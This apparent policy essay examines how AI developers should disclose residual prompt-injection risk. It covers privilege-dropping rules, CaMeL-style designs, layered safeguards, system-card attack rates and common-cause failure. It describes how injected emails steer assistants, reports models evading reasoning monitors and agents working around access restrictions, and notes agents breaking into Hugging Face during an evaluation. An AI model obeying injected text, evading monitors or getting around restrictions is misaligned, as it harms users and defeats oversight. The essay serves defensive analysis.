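### Dropping to the privileges of whoever wrote the text

A deployer without CaMeL can still use a simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger operate its internal tools, so it should not let a model do so while reading the stranger's email.

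Suppose the assistant works for an employee named Priya and starts with her ability to search her mailbox, open the sales and payroll folders and send mail. It then opens an email from an unknown sender, who can do nothing to the company except send it email. For the rest of that session, the assistant may not search the mailbox, open either folder or write to anyone as Priya. It may still show her a summary, because the sender could already show her text by emailing her.

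If the email comes from a colleague who can open the sales folder but not the payroll folder, the assistant keeps its access to sales but loses its access to payroll. If it reads the colleague's email and the stranger's together, it keeps only the permissions that both senders have. Kolluri and colleagues use a similar rule for what the assistant may send out. If Ana, Ben and Cat may read one document, and Ben, Cat and Dev may read another, then a text based on both may go only to Ben and Cat.

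Ordinary office habits make the rule hard to apply. When a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the stranger's privileges should apply because the stranger wrote the text, but mail systems record who sent a message much better than who wrote each paragraph. Most working mailboxes are also full of outside text, so an assistant that followed the rule strictly would have almost no privileges for most of the day. In practice, the developer would have to combine the rule with a quarantined reader, so that the part of the assistant with tools never receives the stranger's text.

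The rule would also make disclosures easy to read. The developer could list the kinds of author whose text the assistant reads and state what the assistant can still do after reading text from each. A deployer would most need to know if the assistant can still do everything the employee can do after reading text from anyone on the internet.

### The cost in completed tasks

Critics of bounding designs object mainly that the resulting agents do less. Measurements support this, though the results vary widely by task.

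*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. No attack succeeded in 629 attempts, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a looser design that lets the agent choose each next step, completed 59 and let a few attacks through. On the banking tasks alone, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 67% to 71% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With the policies on, every attacked run that finished resisted the attack.

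In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and whose planner writes out every branch in advance. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude agent had completed, it completed 57% when allowed five attempts at each and 28% when allowed one. Some risk remained, because what the screen shows can still influence which of the prepared branches the agent takes.

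The worst result comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which includes 60 tasks where the agent discovers partway through what it has to do next, such as logging in before it can pay. Three commercial models without a defence completed between 52% and 60% of the tasks. CaMeL completed none with any of the models tested, so the fact that no attack succeeded doesn't show that it can protect a working agent.

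That zero follows almost directly from the design, since CaMeL fixes its plan before it reads anything. *From Models to Services* (2026) makes the general point that a design that isolates the planner cannot express a task whose steps must depend on untrusted data. Li and colleagues count only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so AgentDojo probably understates how much this limits open-ended work. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that most published defences cannot support tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way. The email assistant can easily plan "summarise this morning's mail" in advance, but "do whatever the customers ask for" is hard to plan before reading the emails.

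Defenders of bounding designs can fairly reply that the loss in task completion seems to shrink as models improve, and that better engineering also reduces it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Garby and colleagues built an alternative that lets the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it has seen any. With its checks on, this system completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks and resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. CaMeL's completion rate was roughly the same with no policies, so the halving is not inevitable.

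Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison. They argue that an unprotected agent looks capable partly because testers let it act freely, whereas a careful company would make it ask permission before every consequential action. In their tests with OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent could finish 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50% for FIDES, an existing design that resembles CaMeL, and 59% for their own planner. Fewer requests also make people less likely to tire and approve everything.

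The point is fair for companies that insist on approvals, but less persuasive for those that would let the agent act alone. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, as does the team behind FIDES.

A disclosure standard that credits only controls that limit the damage does not force anyone to use CaMeL. A developer could keep selling a flexible assistant as long as it stated the worst possible outcome, and could offer the restrictions as an option, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode.

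The weakest part of the strict view seems to be that it gives no credit for a better filter. Two flexible assistants with the same permissions would have the same worst-outcome statement, even if one had a filter that stopped half of all attacks and the other had one that stopped 99.9%. This gives developers less reason to build better filters, a drawback shared by Europe's 2012 ban on crediting device instructions. A standard could avoid this by requiring developers to disclose both the worst outcome and the filter's miss rate, and forbidding them to use the miss rate to soften the description of the worst outcome.

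### Harms that no permission can cap

Some harms come through a product's main function, so there is no separate feature to switch off. Examples include a summary that presents a fraudulent invoice as urgent and an assistant that gives bad medical or financial advice, whether or not anyone attacked it. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover a model that makes things up or misunderstands its task.

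The two attacks that succeeded against the design of Garby and colleagues were of a related kind. The user had asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a text file, so the agent had to obey the file to complete the task. Tracking where an instruction came from cannot establish whether it is a good one, and Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of the whole approach.

A defender of the strict view can answer that somebody can usually limit the damage at a later step. The assistant may recommend paying the invoice, but the bank can require a second employee to release any payment over £1,000. The developer can also write down the worst outcome, which here is that a reader believes something false and acts on it. Where no later limit exists and the harm is intolerable, David C's advice not to use a language model still applies.

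Crediting only controls that limit the damage works well for payments, but much less well for a patient alone with a chatbot. "The user may believe something false" is true of every system that produces text, so it does not help anyone choose between them. For these harms, how often the system misleads people is nearly all there is to disclose, and a standard that gave that rate no weight would leave deployers with almost no useful information. The rule seems workable only for harms that permissions can cap, such as leaks, payments and deletions.

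### Attackers who give up easily

Willison's "failing grade" assumes an attacker who keeps looking for the 1% of attacks that get through, but many attackers don't. Someone who sends the same phishing email to a million addresses has little reason to study one company's filter, and a filter that stops that email has prevented a real incident.

Models have also become much harder to fool with well-known attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1 with no CaMeL protection. They succeeded 1.5% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5, and never in 949 attempts against GPT-5.5. Willison reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that volunteers in a public challenge emailed a test assistant about 6,000 times to try to extract a secret, and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written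 rules about what it must never do in response to an email.

If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, a tester could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 attacks would succeed. But they were probably not independent, since many came from the same people, and probably not typical, since a volunteer with a few hours to spend is a poor substitute for a criminal who expects to be paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that their own finding of no successful attacks does not show immunity, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and in larger exercises, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model they tried.

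The strict view is right that a low attack success rate among casual attackers should not reassure a company that has something worth a determined attacker's time. But it goes too far if it treats the rate as worthless. A small firm with nothing unusual in its mailboxes will mostly receive mass-produced attacks, and a good filter may prevent most of the incidents it would otherwise have. A bank's security team should start from the worst outcome, because it must expect an attacker who will send the extra 34 emails.

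## The case for layering imperfect safeguards and reporting how they perform

Large AI developers mostly accept that attackers will sometimes get past any single filter. They therefore add more safeguards, so that an attack has to defeat several, and publish how often attacks still succeed in tests. On this view, a developer discloses honestly by reporting measured performance and committing to keep improving it. The email assistant's developer would keep the 98% filter, train the model to ignore instructions in emails, monitor the assistant's actions and ask the employee to approve risky messages. It would then report how well the combination works.

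Security engineers call this approach defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues support it in the *International AI Safety Report* because individual technical safeguards still have significant limitations and several together are harder to defeat. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI applies the idea throughout a model's life. It isolates models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment for public release.

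### How several weak safeguards make harm rare

Suppose again that 1,000 malicious emails arrive in a year and the filter misses 20. If the model follows the hidden instruction in 5% of those, one email a year steers the assistant. If a monitor then stops four out of five of the resulting actions, the company can expect one leak every five years. Even an unreliable monitor, which misses a fifth of its targets, makes leaks five times rarer.

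This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which functional safety engineers also require before multiplying failure rates. An email that gets past the filter may be unusually likely to steer the model too, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples. If half of the 20 emails steer the model, the monitor will let about two leaks through each year, ten times as many as before. Even if the developer measured each layer's failure rate accurately on ordinary attacks, its estimate of the total could be wrong. It should therefore test the layers together and disclose that result, because a deployer cannot work it out from the separate rates.

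Test results for real models also show that how much a layer helps depends on what it is added to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, reports a test of agents in email, messaging and sales software, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The test was run with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, which had a much lower rate without the policy, it cut the rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks hardly changed (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). A deployer who knew only the older model's results would expect the policy to help the newer one more than it does.

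Layering safeguards also has drawbacks. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, a guide for companies that build AI systems, recommends ten measures and warns that they make a system more complicated, can slow it down and sometimes block legitimate actions. Microsoft advises designers to expect some attacks to succeed and describes no single solution as sufficient. It also says that layering "significantly" reduces successful attacks, but gives no figure. That is adequate for design advice, but a disclosure to a customer would need to state how large the reduction is, because that is the main thing the customer needs to know.

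### Microsoft's probabilistic and deterministic measures

Microsoft's July 2025 account of its own defences is more specific about which measures it considers probabilistic and which deterministic.

| Aim | Probabilistic measures | Deterministic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the injection | Standing instructions to the model, and Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted | Mainly research designs, such as FIDES |
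| Detect the injection | Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages | None, since this is still an open research problem |
| Prevent the impact | (None named) | Access controls on sensitive files, and blocks on known ways of leaking data |

Microsoft adds user approval for cases where it cannot sufficiently detect or mitigate an impact, without assigning it to either column.

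Microsoft prefers deterministic measures where they are available and does not rely on stopping every injection. It tries to design products so that a successful injection does not harm the customer, and compares this to the protections that keep attackers from exploiting ordinary programming errors. Microsoft and the NCSC are therefore fairly close on design. They differ more over how much the filters matter, since Microsoft counts them as part of the defence while a strict standard would give them no credit.

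The word "deterministic" can still mislead. After an outside researcher showed that an attacker could use one of Microsoft's products to leak data, Microsoft blocked that route completely, then looked for variants and blocked other routes, such as certain untrusted links. Each block is certain to work against its own route, but the overall protection against leaks is only as complete as Microsoft's list of routes, and Willison's newsletter describes the possible routes as almost limitless. A customer who reads "we deterministically block data exfiltration" could easily mistake these specific guarantees for a general one.

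Microsoft also treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a leak or an action the user did not intend. This is sensible for deciding which bugs to fix first, because outside text is supposed to influence a summary. But it is less clear how Microsoft would classify the phishing campaign that Barracuda found, in which hidden text was meant to make the assistant vouch for the email. The user might trust the attacker even though the assistant leaked nothing and took no action.

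Google describes a similar mixture for its Gemini 2.5 models. It trained the models on attacks, then added content classifiers, security reminders for the model, removal of suspicious links, requests for user confirmation, and notices to users about mitigated attacks. Its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive, so that attackers must use methods that are easier to spot or need more resources. This is realistic, but a deployer would want to know roughly how much an attack now costs and whether its own data is worth that much to an attacker.

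### The comparison with scams

OpenAI's post about its browser agent compares prompt injection with scams and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Most people bank online even though they don't expect scams to be eliminated. If prompt injection is similar, a developer that admits its safeguards are incomplete is describing a normal business risk, and customers should ask how often attacks succeed and whether that rate is falling.

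The comparison is good, but it supports limiting damage at least as much as filtering. Banks screen payments for fraud, but they also cap transfers. Few customers would accept a bank with excellent screening if anyone who got past it could empty their account.

Scams also differ from prompt injection in how failures spread, because people vary in what fools them, whereas copies of the same model have the same weaknesses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an email that tells an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send that email to a thousand inboxes and, if it works, compromise every agent that summarises it. An average failure rate of 2% therefore doesn't show whether 20 companies in 1,000 will suffer a leak, or whether none will until someone finds the right wording and a large share of them suffer one in the same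 week.

### What system cards report about prompt injection

Developers now publish specific figures on how their safeguards perform. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in its internal automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections arrive in third-party content, such as email, rather than from the user. OpenAI also asked Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, to test the model with 1,810 selected attacks. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

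Both results describe the same model, but the first implies about one failure per 480 queries and the second about one per 12 scenarios. The two tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, since the first alone would make the model look safer.

Anthropic has sometimes given more detail. The news site VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated attack success rates by type of task, number of attempts, and whether added safeguards were on. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. Newer Claude models have replaced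 Opus 4.6, so these figures are a poor guide to current risk, but they are a good example of disclosure. A deployer can see from them that attacks are much less likely to succeed in the coding environment than when the model operates a computer, and that the safeguards reduce the risk but leave much of it in place.

| Model | What the attackers targeted | Attempts | Added safeguards | Success rate |
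|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents in OpenAI's automated tests | Average per query | Not specified with the result | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
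| Successor to Claude Opus 4.7 | 129 browser environments | Average per attempt | Off | 31.5% |

This table does not support a ranking of the companies. VentureBeat makes this point about the 31.5% in the last row, which it set beside a robustness score of 0.963 for an OpenAI model. The OpenAI score came from known attacks on one type of task, while Anthropic's rate came from an attacker that adapted to what the model did. Anthropic chose a harder test and got a worse-looking number, so a rule that required "an attack success rate" without specifying the test would reward companies for choosing easy ones.

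A precise success rate can still be ambiguous without a stated denominator. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the Claude Fable 5 card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The 0.41% could be the share of attempts that succeeded, which would mean attackers averaged about 0.8 successes per scenario, or the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, which would mean they failed completely in all but about one in 240. A deployer would make very different decisions depending on which is correct, and a standard could remove the doubt by requiring developers to state the denominator.

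Deployers also need the result for the exact model they are buying. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol, a sibling of Astra, failed against 2.87% of indirect attacks. That is about 14 times Astra's rate in what appears to be the same kind of test, so a company that chose Sol after reading only Astra's card would have the wrong failure rate.

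Sometimes the tested product includes more than one model. Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1 in the setup its users get, where a classifier can block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Testing the product as sold is the right choice, but it makes the result depend on how often the older model answers, and the result could change if Anthropic adjusts the classifier.

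Google has disclosed less. In its November 2025 launch documents for Gemini 3, it claimed stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number, according to VentureBeat. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and explores misalignment, but does not include prompt injection among its risk domains. A deployer choosing between assistants built on Gemini 3 and Opus 4.6 would have seen alarming figures only for Opus 4.6, and might have picked Gemini 3 for that reason alone.

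### What they report about misuse

System cards also cover safeguards against users who want harmful help, often by reporting how the model behaves with part of its protection removed. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The model was given 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, and refused 90.3% of them. It also completed 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate security requests, so it was not simply refusing everything. In a separate test of 112 harmful tasks on a computer, it refused 85.71% and complied with the rest.

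OpenAI likewise tests jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) against GPT-6 Astra alone. It says this measures only one layer of protection and that classifiers in the released product make jailbreaks much harder. In one version of the test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in response to any of an attacker's attempts.

Testing a layer by itself makes sense because strong outer safeguards could hide a weak model. But these results don't show how many of the harmful requests would have succeeded against the full product. That rate is presumably lower, perhaps by a lot. Publishing both figures, as the Opus 4.6 card did for prompt injection, would be more useful.

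The missing figure matters because companies rely on these safeguards when they decide what to release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. If those safeguards fail, the victims may be people who have never used Claude. Disclosure to customers does little to protect them, which is a reason to give regulators or outside evaluators the full results as well.

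### Lockdown Mode and "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI has gone beyond reporting rates. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a restricted version of the product and labels for some of the features that remain risky.

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that reduces the ways a prompt injection could send a user's information outside ChatGPT. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also limits or turns off images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, network access from the Canvas editor, live connections to other services, and file downloads. OpenAI disables some features entirely because it cannot give strong guarantees about them.

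OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations, including businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and said most users did not need it. On 4 June 2026 it announced that it was extending the mode to personal and small business accounts. Users can still choose to keep the features instead, and an administrator can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, while the mode is on.

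Lockdown Mode is mostly a bounding control. Like the block on outside addresses, it does nothing to stop an injected document from producing a misleading summary. Its limits also depend on the administrator, who can reopen a route the mode was meant to close by allowing an app that can send messages to anyone. In its June announcement, OpenAI claims only that the mode "reduces the ways" information could get out, which is more accurate than calling the whole arrangement deterministic.

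The "Elevated Risk" label applies to a short list of features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding assistant Codex. In Codex, for example, it appears on the screen where a developer can give the assistant internet access, with an explanation of what the setting changes, what risks it may introduce, and when access is appropriate. The explanation combines disclosure of residual risk with information for safety, and users see it when they are deciding, which is much better than putting it in a manual. OpenAI admits that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of these features. The label does not include a success rate or describe the worst outcome.

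OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it decides that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. It has not published a threshold, so it alone decides when the warning is no longer necessary, much as device manufacturers decide which residual risks are "significant". If the label disappeared from internet access, users might conclude that the attacks no longer work, when OpenAI had only judged that they succeed rarely enough. A standard could let the developer make the warning less prominent at that point but require it to keep the residual risk in the documentation.

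Because Lockdown Mode is optional, the developer should disclose the risk both with it on and with it off, in line with the distinction in the machinery rules. The developer of an email assistant, for example, should not be able to advertise the product's safety based on a setting that most customers have never turned on.

### Safeguards against the model's own behaviour

Layering is also the main protection against models that misbehave without any attacker. Developers use alignment training to make models behave as intended, including in situations the training did not cover. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, wrote in December 2026 that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Alignment training is therefore an incomplete mitigation,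 like the email filter.

The GPT-6 Astra card shows how much a disclosure can depend on which cases a company tests. In one test, a second model refused to let the agent run a command, and OpenAI checked whether the agent tried to get around the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, the agent met obstacles such as an access-denied message while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra still did so in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations with the outer safeguards off. Still, reporting only the first test would have misled readers about how GPT-6 Astra treats restrictions.

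OpenAI amended the card six days after publication to state that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. That sentence is worth copying into a standard almost unchanged.

Developers add monitors because alignment is imperfect, but these monitors can become less effective as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read, and could sometimes evade them when testers told it to try. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for the November models, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra controlled its reasoning even better in some tests. Mowshowitz expects that monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most. That may be too pessimistic, since monitors can also watch a model's actions, but developers who report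 that a model behaves better should also report any change in how well monitoring works.

A layer also protects only where the developer has switched it on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had an adequate control but was not using it where the failure occurred. The same could happen with the email assistant if the filter covered the desktop version but not the phone app, and the filter's miss rate would not reveal the gap.

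### Whether a low rate looks like a solved problem

Critics of this kind of disclosure worry that a very low failure rate will lead customers to treat the problem as solved. A manager who reads "99.79%" may give the assistant access to payroll because of it. OpenAI's wording could encourage this. The company describes GPT-6 Astra's resistance to direct attacks as "saturated" at 99.99%, and it has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models score so well on them. Researchers call a test saturated when it can no longer tell good models apart, but a customer could reasonably think the word means that attackers can no longer find attacks that work.

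Developers can reply that they have repeatedly said the problem isn't solved. Microsoft tells designers to assume that attacks will get through, OpenAI compares the problem to scams, and Anthropic reports tests in which its models did badly. Developers can add that the improvement is real, as the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks suggests, and that customers could not see it if companies published only warnings. The published rates also don't always make the product look good, because developers often deliberately choose difficult test cases.

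This is a good defence of publishing rates, which is plainly better than hiding them, but a less convincing defence of how the rates reach customers. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and a caveat on one page does not help a manager who sees only a percentage in a sales presentation. Developers could fix much of this by stating the success rate, the test conditions and the worst outcome together, for example: "Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, and a successful attack could send any message in the mailbox to anyone."

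The promise to keep improving needs a similar check, because a newer model can do worse than an older one. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance in both GPT-6.2 models and partly made up for them by adjusting how readily the models refuse high-risk requests. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection in coding better than its successor did. Both companies were right to report this. But a deployer whose supplier updates the model automatically may have approved the assistant based on the older result, and would need notice of the decline before the update takes effect.

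## Can the two kinds of control be told apart and measured?

Publishing success rates and crediting only damage limits both require telling the two kinds of control apart. This can usually be done by assuming that the attacker gets past every judgement a control relies on, and checking whether the control still limits the harm. A low failure rate or the word "deterministic" doesn't settle the question. Testers can measure a filter by attacking it repeatedly, but for a cap they mostly need to check what it covers and whether it is on.

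### How a small failure rate adds up

Suppose each malicious email has a 1% chance of steering the assistant. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 95% for 300.

Real attempts are rarely independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, on coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% each would have given 38% after ten and over 99% after 100. Probably some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, and attackers spent most of their later attempts on the hard ones. A deployer whose setup resembles an easier scenario would then face a higher risk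 than the overall results suggest. An attacker who targets a single setup and learns from each failure could also succeed more often than independent attempts would. Developers should therefore report measured results for several numbers of attempts, because deployers can't calculate them from the single-attempt result.

The rate also depends on the attacker's method. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around small, older open models. When a separate model screened requests, one kind of automated attack succeeded 3% of the time, and another succeeded 19% of the time even with about a thirtieth of the search budget.

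*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to the defence. On one small model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. However, the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap.

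### A filter, a cap and both

Suppose the assistant can look up customer records. It faces 1,000 attacks a year, 10% of which succeed, and each successful attack can expose up to 100,000 records. The company could add a filter that stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, a cap of 100 records per incident, or both.

| Controls | Successful attacks a year | Records exposed a year, at most | Worst single incident |
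|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Filter | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Cap | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

The first two columns of figures are averages, and a record that leaks twice counts twice. With the filter alone, each attack still has a 1% chance of success, so at least one attack will almost certainly succeed within the year and leak up to 100,000 records.

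A filter would have to stop 99.9% of the successes to match the cap's yearly total of 10,000 records. A company with that filter would have no leak in about nine years out of ten and then lose up to 100,000 records at once, while a company with the cap would have about 100 small leaks every year. A yearly average would not show this difference, which could affect which control a company chooses. An online shop might prefer the small leaks, while a clinic for which exposing any patient's record is a serious matter might prefer the filter.

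The word "incident" also needs a definition. An attacker who succeeds 1,000 times, and gets 100 different records each time, can collect all 100,000. This takes about 10,000 attempts at a 10% success rate and about 100,000 with the filter added, so better filters are still useful even with a cap. A cap of 100 records a day would be firmer, limiting the year's total to 36,500 however many attacks succeed, but it would also stop the assistant from doing any legitimate job that needs 500 records in an afternoon.

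### What a second layer is worth

Developers who stack safeguards usually justify it by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the simplest version, in which ten independent safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, so all ten fail together only once in ten billion times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that, for generative AI, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

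Reliability engineers have a simple way to correct the multiplication. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) divides a component's failures into independent failures and those that share a cause with failures in similar components. The fraction with a shared cause is called the beta factor, or common-cause share.

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and have a common-cause share of 0.2, two percentage points of each layer's failure rate come from causes that defeat both layers, and the other eight are independent. Both layers then fail together about 2.6% of the time (2% plus 8% of 8%), compared with 1% if their failures were fully independent.

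Adding layers helps little if they share the same weakness. A third 10% layer lowers the figure from 2.6% to about 2.05%, and even ten layers cannot get it below 2%, or one in 50. If the ten layers failed independently, the figure would be one in ten billion.

A share of 0.2 is high for industrial equipment, but plausible. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested shares from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The industry's 2013 handbook had used 5% to 7%, so engineers had been too optimistic about duplicate equipment, even in an industry that keeps good records.

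Some AI safeguards seem to share far more of their failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) uses 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. The formula above gives a common-cause share of about 0.46.

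A judge combined with a set of 174 fixed rules did much better. Alone, the rules missed 13.4% and the judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, depending on the pair and the scoring, while the rules plus one judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

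This suggests that developers should combine different mechanisms, but the evidence is limited. Nobody in Yang's study was trying to defeat the safeguards, and although Yang did not detect a link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors, one may still exist. Even if a layer's errors are independent, it can miss many dangerous actions. The rules missed 52.9% of those in a collection about cloud systems and other areas they had not been written for.

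A layer's own score can also mislead. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's misses fell by about 20%, but the extra rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed. The developer of a product that already used three judges could truthfully have announced a 20% improvement in its rule set, even though the product would have been no safer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem when they measured safeguards one at a time and combined the results. In every comparison precise enough to be informative, the combined results underestimated the assembled system's attack success rate. They also gave a refusal rate of 60% for harmless requests, when the actual rate was 83%. The study used old models and attacks that sought harmful content, not prompt injections, so its numbers won't carry over to an email assistant. The case for testing the whole system probably still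 applies, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives.

### What a clean test record shows

Testers sometimes see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

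Drug companies already use the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect them to use it to set an upper limit on how common a side effect could be when it did not appear in trials. The method can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Overestimating a safeguard's failure rate in the same way seems acceptable because it stops a developer from claiming perfect security after 50 clean tests, which are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

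The limit is only as reliable as the detection. When a study reports that a drug caused no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a prompt injection test.

### Two evaluations of controls outside the model

Two studies from 2026 report that attacks very rarely succeeded against controls that run in ordinary software outside the model. Both studies come from companies that sell AI security products or testing, and both results are weaker than they first appear.

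Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's standing instructions. An automated attacker tried to extract them, adapting its attacks over up to 500 rounds of ten attempts each. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was an output check, in which ordinary code compared each reply with the text of the instructions and blocked any match. The researchers report no leaks in 15,000 attacks against it, which by the rule of three would put the leak rate below one in 5,000.

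However, the researchers also counted leaks by searching for exact matches. If the model had revealed a secret in an encoded or reworded form, the check would have let it through and the count would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this blind spot. It means that the zero was close to inevitable, and that the one in 5,000 applies only to exact copies. (The total is unclear as well, since they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

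The same study contains better evidence for layering than its headline suggests. When the researchers removed the output check and kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. But none of these leaks scored above 0.1 on the study's severity scale, where a single complete secret would have scored 0.3. So the imperfect defences together also kept every secret from appearing word for word, although each had failed within 300 rounds when used alone.

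The study also shows how much the length of a test matters. One defence leaked only a trivial fragment in a test of 250 attacks, but in a longer test it failed almost completely at round 277, after more than 2,700 attacks.

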